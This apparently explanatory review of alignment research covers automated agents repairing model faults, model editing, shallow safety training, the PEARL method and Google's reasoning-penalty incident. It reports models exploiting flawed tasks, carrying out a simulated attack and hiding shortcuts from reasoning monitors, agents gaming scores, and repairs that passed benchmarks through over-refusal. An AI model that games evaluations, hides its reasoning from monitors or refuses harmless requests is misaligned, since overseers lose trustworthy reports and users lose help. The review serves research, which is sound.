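Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it suspects that a habit of exploiting flawed training tasks explains much of the difference between models in the escape test. In a third simulation, based on a real attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, none of these eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues said their methods could not make up for this kind of training.

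Some evidence also supported their approach, as adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept separate from training. But a developer can build held-out tests only for situations that somebody has thought of. The audits Anthropic ran before releasing its models had not warned of misbehaviour this serious, because none of them included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

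### How well does alignment training generalize?

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a much less hopeful assessment than the company had published in May. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

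The two assessments conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues report several methods that generalized well, but they measured this on a limited set of tests. Some of their datasets had only a minor effect on honeypot results, including ten thousand examples of correct behaviour and advice that had not been through the final rewrite. The difference they found between a model's statements about Claude and its statements about itself is an example of the narrowness that Lindsey describes. Lindsey makes a general judgement and gives no measurement to compare with the fall from 22% to 1%.

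Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained their models on explanations addressed to the user, with the separate reasoning stage switched off. If a model writes out less of its thinking, its explanations become weaker evidence of why it acted. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity had already found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state justified.

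The experiments also used mostly small and medium-sized Claude models, and the methods may not work as well on more capable ones. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models were mostly well aligned but future ones remained a serious worry. A more convincing test would give two copies of a large model the same training in coding and other skills, train only one of them on the advice and documents as well, and have an outside laboratory compare them on situations Anthropic hadn't seen.

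## Repairing faults one at a time, and whether the repairs last

A large part of the case against targeted fixes is the labour they require. Someone has to notice each fault, collect examples, train the model and check the result, then start again on the next fault. If an AI system could do this for less than a thousand dollars a fault, a developer might reasonably work through the whole list. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude agents repair ten faults. People chose only the faults, the tests and the rules.

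### Ten repairs by automated researchers

Each fault had its own target, a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. The team chose three to five public benchmarks for the agents to work on, one more to hide from them, and three tests of general ability. A run went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the training code.
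3. A monitor, also Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The code trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents posted their scores and code to a shared forum and began again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

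gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across all the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another gives a geometric mean of √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

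| Fault | Gap closed (%) | What the hidden benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96 | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82 | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79 | An agent with tools |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67 | A different family of disguises |
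| Social bias | 60 | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57 | Cases under European privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41 | New text adventures |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40 | Checks of summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26 | False premises over several turns |

None of these methods significantly lowered the ability scores. The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team then tested the repaired models with Petri, an open-source tool that stages adversarial conversations with a model and grades its behaviour. The repaired models did better for almost every fault and conversation length.

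The hidden benchmarks are fair held-out tests, but the team required each one to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. For example, the team treats lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a repair for one didn't have to work on the other. The results therefore show that the repairs work on new subjects and formats, which was easier to achieve in the sycophancy experiments than a repair that works on a new form of the same fault.

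Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing better behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception on Petri, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five working the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors. The 28 safety researchers whose ideas the team collected for comparison earned $150 an hour. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

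### What the agents needed

A developer who wants easy repairs still needs several good tests of each fault. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of it. The method did transfer to a hidden benchmark, where it closed 69.4% of the gap. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three others.

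Refusing more often was an easy way to improve a single score. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check because they refused harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. The medical model could similarly appear to fix its sycophancy by declining to discuss antibiotics.

Automated researchers like these can't repair a fault that nobody has measured. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins for months without any benchmark for it, and an automated researcher would have had no score to improve until somebody wrote one.

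The sycophancy runs also raise a question about how much good data can help. Agents restricted to plain SFT closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whether they used public datasets or built their own examples. Agents that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%, mostly by steering the copy's activations away from sycophancy before training the model to match it.

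In the blackmail experiments, by contrast, better-written examples accounted for most of the difference. But the model here had only 2 billion parameters and may have been unable to write good examples for itself. Each setting also had only one run.

### Effects on the other nine faults

The ten main runs can't show what each repair did to the other nine faults, because each run measured only the fault it targeted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could have made another fault worse without affecting the score. They cite evidence from Africa and Mani that consistency training, one of the remedies for sycophancy, can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. They also don't report combining any of the ten repairs in one model, as a developer working through a list of faults would have to do.

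Instead, they tried repairing ten faults in a single training run. Some of these faults were on the first list, but others, such as emotional reliance and help with self-harm, were new. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger open models, with eight processors per agent, and Petri scored every attempt on all ten faults.

| Model | Average Petri score before | Average Petri score after | Attempts that improved all ten faults |
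|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 6.20 | 4.92 | 116 of 340 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.54 | 4.30 | 141 of 227 |

The faults mostly improved together. The most common exception was help with harmful projects, which got worse in 135 of the 340 attempts on the smaller model, but usually by too little to distinguish from chance. The repairs did more harm to helpfulness. The highest-scoring version of GLM-4-32B scored more than twice as well as the version eventually chosen, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 attempts rejected on that model, 69 had this problem.

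In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best solution closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5, because it had tuned its solution against the same Petri audit that produced both figures. A fairer test would compare the repaired and released models on faults outside the audit.

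Nobody tested whether any of these repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The ability checks in the main runs covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a repair could have damaged another skill unnoticed. Anthropic says in its summary that the faults were narrower than those in real products and didn't include political bias.

### When thousands of corrections accumulate

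Researchers have made far more corrections to single facts than to larger faults. In this approach, called model editing, they usually calculate a change to the weights directly instead of training on many examples.

Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A weight matrix *W* takes a key *k*, the activations for a subject such as "United States", and returns a value *v* that leads to an answer, such as the president's name. To change the answer, an editing method finds the value that would produce the new name, then looks for a change Δ such that

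(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

while the outputs for other keys stay as close as possible to what they were.

ROME, an early method that edits facts by changing the weights in one layer, worked well for a single fact. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied it repeatedly to the same model. At first nearly every edit succeeded, although the model slowly lost earlier edits and changed its answers about related subjects. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at simple language tasks. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduced a revised version that preserved the model's other abilities over long sequences of edits, though slightly fewer edits succeeded.

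Repairs made with current methods last much longer. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. The CounterFact dataset contains false statements for the model to adopt, and the ZsRE dataset contains questions with true answers.

| Dataset | Edits | Recalled the edit | Recalled it when reworded | Kept its answers to unrelated questions | MMLU accuracy |
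|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

Two established editors had failed on a similar model after about 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by how far the weights can drift. Most methods calculate each edit from weights that earlier edits have changed. If a method ignores the earlier edits, the worst-case drift grows in proportion to their number, *t*. If it is designed to preserve them, the drift grows with 1 + ln *t*, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues' method keeps a running record of the edits and produces the same weights as making them all at once in the original model. Its worst-case drift doesn't grow with *t*. The weights match exactly only when the edits to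 different layers don't affect one another.

The model still worked after the edits, but on CounterFact it gave the new answer to a reworded prompt only about half the time. Its scores on unrelated questions were already very low after 1,000 edits, but the figures don't include the unedited model, so it isn't clear how much the edits lowered them.

Earlier edits can even help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that still work after 20,000 edits, made in batches. All of them keep a running average and spread of the signals they use to calculate changes, and rescale each new signal accordingly. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. With it, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the model had already received those in the first half, because the method had more data for its averages.

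Other methods handle similar numbers of edits in different ways. *MEMOIR* (2025) handled 15,000 edits by storing them in a separate memory module, so that they overwrite each other less. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses which layers to edit for each fact. In its examples, both old and new edits were intact after 20,000 edits, while rival methods often produced garbled text or had lost the older facts.

These totals depend heavily on how researchers score an edit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether a model could use edited facts while following instructions. Its method, which did better than competing methods built for long sequences, scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. Gupta and colleagues found that a model taught a fact as the answer to a question failed about 70% of the time to complete a sentence stating the same fact.

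Teaching facts in a broader context may help repairs last. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story and trains the model to reason with it. Over five batches of edits, the model lost only a little of what it had learned earlier, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

A habit such as flattery affects many more of a model's answers than a single fact does, so 10,000 successful factual edits don't imply that ten behavioural repairs would be compatible. Still, the editing results are a reason to keep the data from every earlier repair and retrain on all of it together, as Chen and colleagues did in their joint runs, instead of applying each repair on top of the last.

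### Safety training a few tokens deep

A repair also has to survive later, unrelated training. One reason it may not is that safety training can change little more than how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Because a base model can already continue a refusal, safety training can succeed by teaching it to start one.

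The trained models seem to have taken this shortcut. Their word probabilities differed from the base model's mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models completed it more often as the opening grew longer, going from almost never to more than half the time.

Fine-tuning can undo such shallow training very quickly. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

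Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper. SFT examples don't normally begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. If the medical model learned its correction this way, it would begin "Antibiotics don't work against flu" but might still recommend a dose if something led it to begin with "Yes".

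### How PEARL teaches a model to recover

He and colleagues based their method for durable repairs, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), on this finding. They tested it on the two model organisms described at the start, one that cheats when given a hint and one that gives harmful answers after training on insecure code.

The training set for the cheating model had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of them with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Some hints were claims that a professor had endorsed the answer, and others looked like grading code, a data label or a system note. In the training responses, the model reasons normally, notices the hint partway through and switches to the planted answer. The cheating rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but answers with the planted option when the hint is present.

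The repairs for the cheating model used 1,000 questions with hints. SFT trained the model on these questions paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that, like TruthRL, compares answers within a group. It sampled four answers to each question and gave +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one.

PEARL adds starting points from inside bad answers:

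1. Sample many answers from the cheating model and keep those that choose the planted option.
2. If needed, give the model a short round of SFT so that it sometimes answers correctly.
3. For each question, let the model answer once from the beginning and twice from partway through a saved bad answer, cut at a random point. One such opening might end, "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)."
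4. Sample four continuations from each starting point and score only the new text.
5. Compare each continuation with the others from the same starting point, and make the better ones more likely.

The comparison in the last step uses

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model is already partly repaired. When it starts from the beginning of a question, all four of its answers are right, so every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When it starts from the middle of a bad answer, perhaps one continuation recovers and three go on to cheat. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. The model therefore keeps learning in the situations where it still fails.

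### Which repairs lasted

To compare how long the repairs last, He and colleagues trained each repaired model further, either on unrelated reasoning examples or on new examples of the fault. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, in percent:

| Repair | Right after the repair | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
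| SFT | 5.9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

The cheating model followed hints 70.3% of the time before repair, compared with 26.1% for the original GPT-OSS-20B. All three repairs brought the rate below the original's, and it stayed below after unrelated training. The SFT and GRPO versions became worse than the original only after training on 2,000 new cheating examples.

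In a further control, the researchers cut off bad answers in the same way but used SFT to teach the model a fixed, written recovery. The model's cheating rate was 8.4% after the repair and 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than ordinary SFT. PEARL's advantage therefore seems to come from the model practising its own recoveries, not just from seeing half-finished bad answers.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, repairs made with plain SFT lasted longer than those made with PEARL. The two versions cheated at similar rates, about 7.5%, after 500 new cheating examples, and SFT's advantage appeared only after 2,000. He and colleagues think SFT benefited from examples aimed directly at the hints. This is plausible, but the same kind of examples didn't give SFT this advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

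The test with unrelated training reveals little about whether repairs last in Qwen3-4B, because the unrelated training was itself a good repair. GRPO without a round of SFT had failed completely on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8%. Training on the 6,000 reasoning examples then lowered the rate to 5.2%, close to the 4.5% for SFT and 4.0% for PEARL.

PEARL's advantage was clearest for the model trained on insecure code. The repairs used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a judge model scored the answers during reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code.

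| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never corrupted or repaired | 1.5 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| GRPO, after a short round of SFT | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| PEARL, after a short round of SFT | 1.0 | 1.7 |

PEARL resisted retraining better than the original model did. The ranking was the same on 48 questions kept out of training, where PEARL's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 2.0% and SFT's from 4.7% to 10.4%. Because the judge that rewarded PEARL also graded the main test, the researchers had three other models grade the answers, and PEARL still did best. Retraining on unrelated reasoning examples didn't bring back the harmful answers under any of these methods.

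Some of PEARL's advantage comes from using more samples, since its standard form generates up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO. When both methods generated 24 answers per question and skipped the round of SFT, only 1.50% of GRPO's answers were harmful after 18,000 insecure-code examples, compared with 0.12% of PEARL's. A developer who can't identify and save bad answers could therefore get much of the benefit by running GRPO for longer.

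PEARL also needs a judge that can recognize the fault, and it trains the model to recover only from the kinds of bad answer that the faulty model gives. Both faults came from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, and a fault learned over trillions of words of pretraining may be harder to remove. The later training in these tests was also much shorter than ordinary post-training.

### Google's accidental penalty

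In the cheating experiments, PEARL and GRPO rewarded the final answer and ignored what the model wrote about the hint. By contrast, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who checked the repair by reading the reasoning would have thought it had worked. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

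The same problem could affect automated repair. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to check the records of 1,601 attempts by their agents, including the agents' reasoning, and it caught cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and one agent wrote that repeating it was "the rational move". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. If a developer penalized those admissions, the monitor would probably catch less cheating even if the agents cheated just as often.
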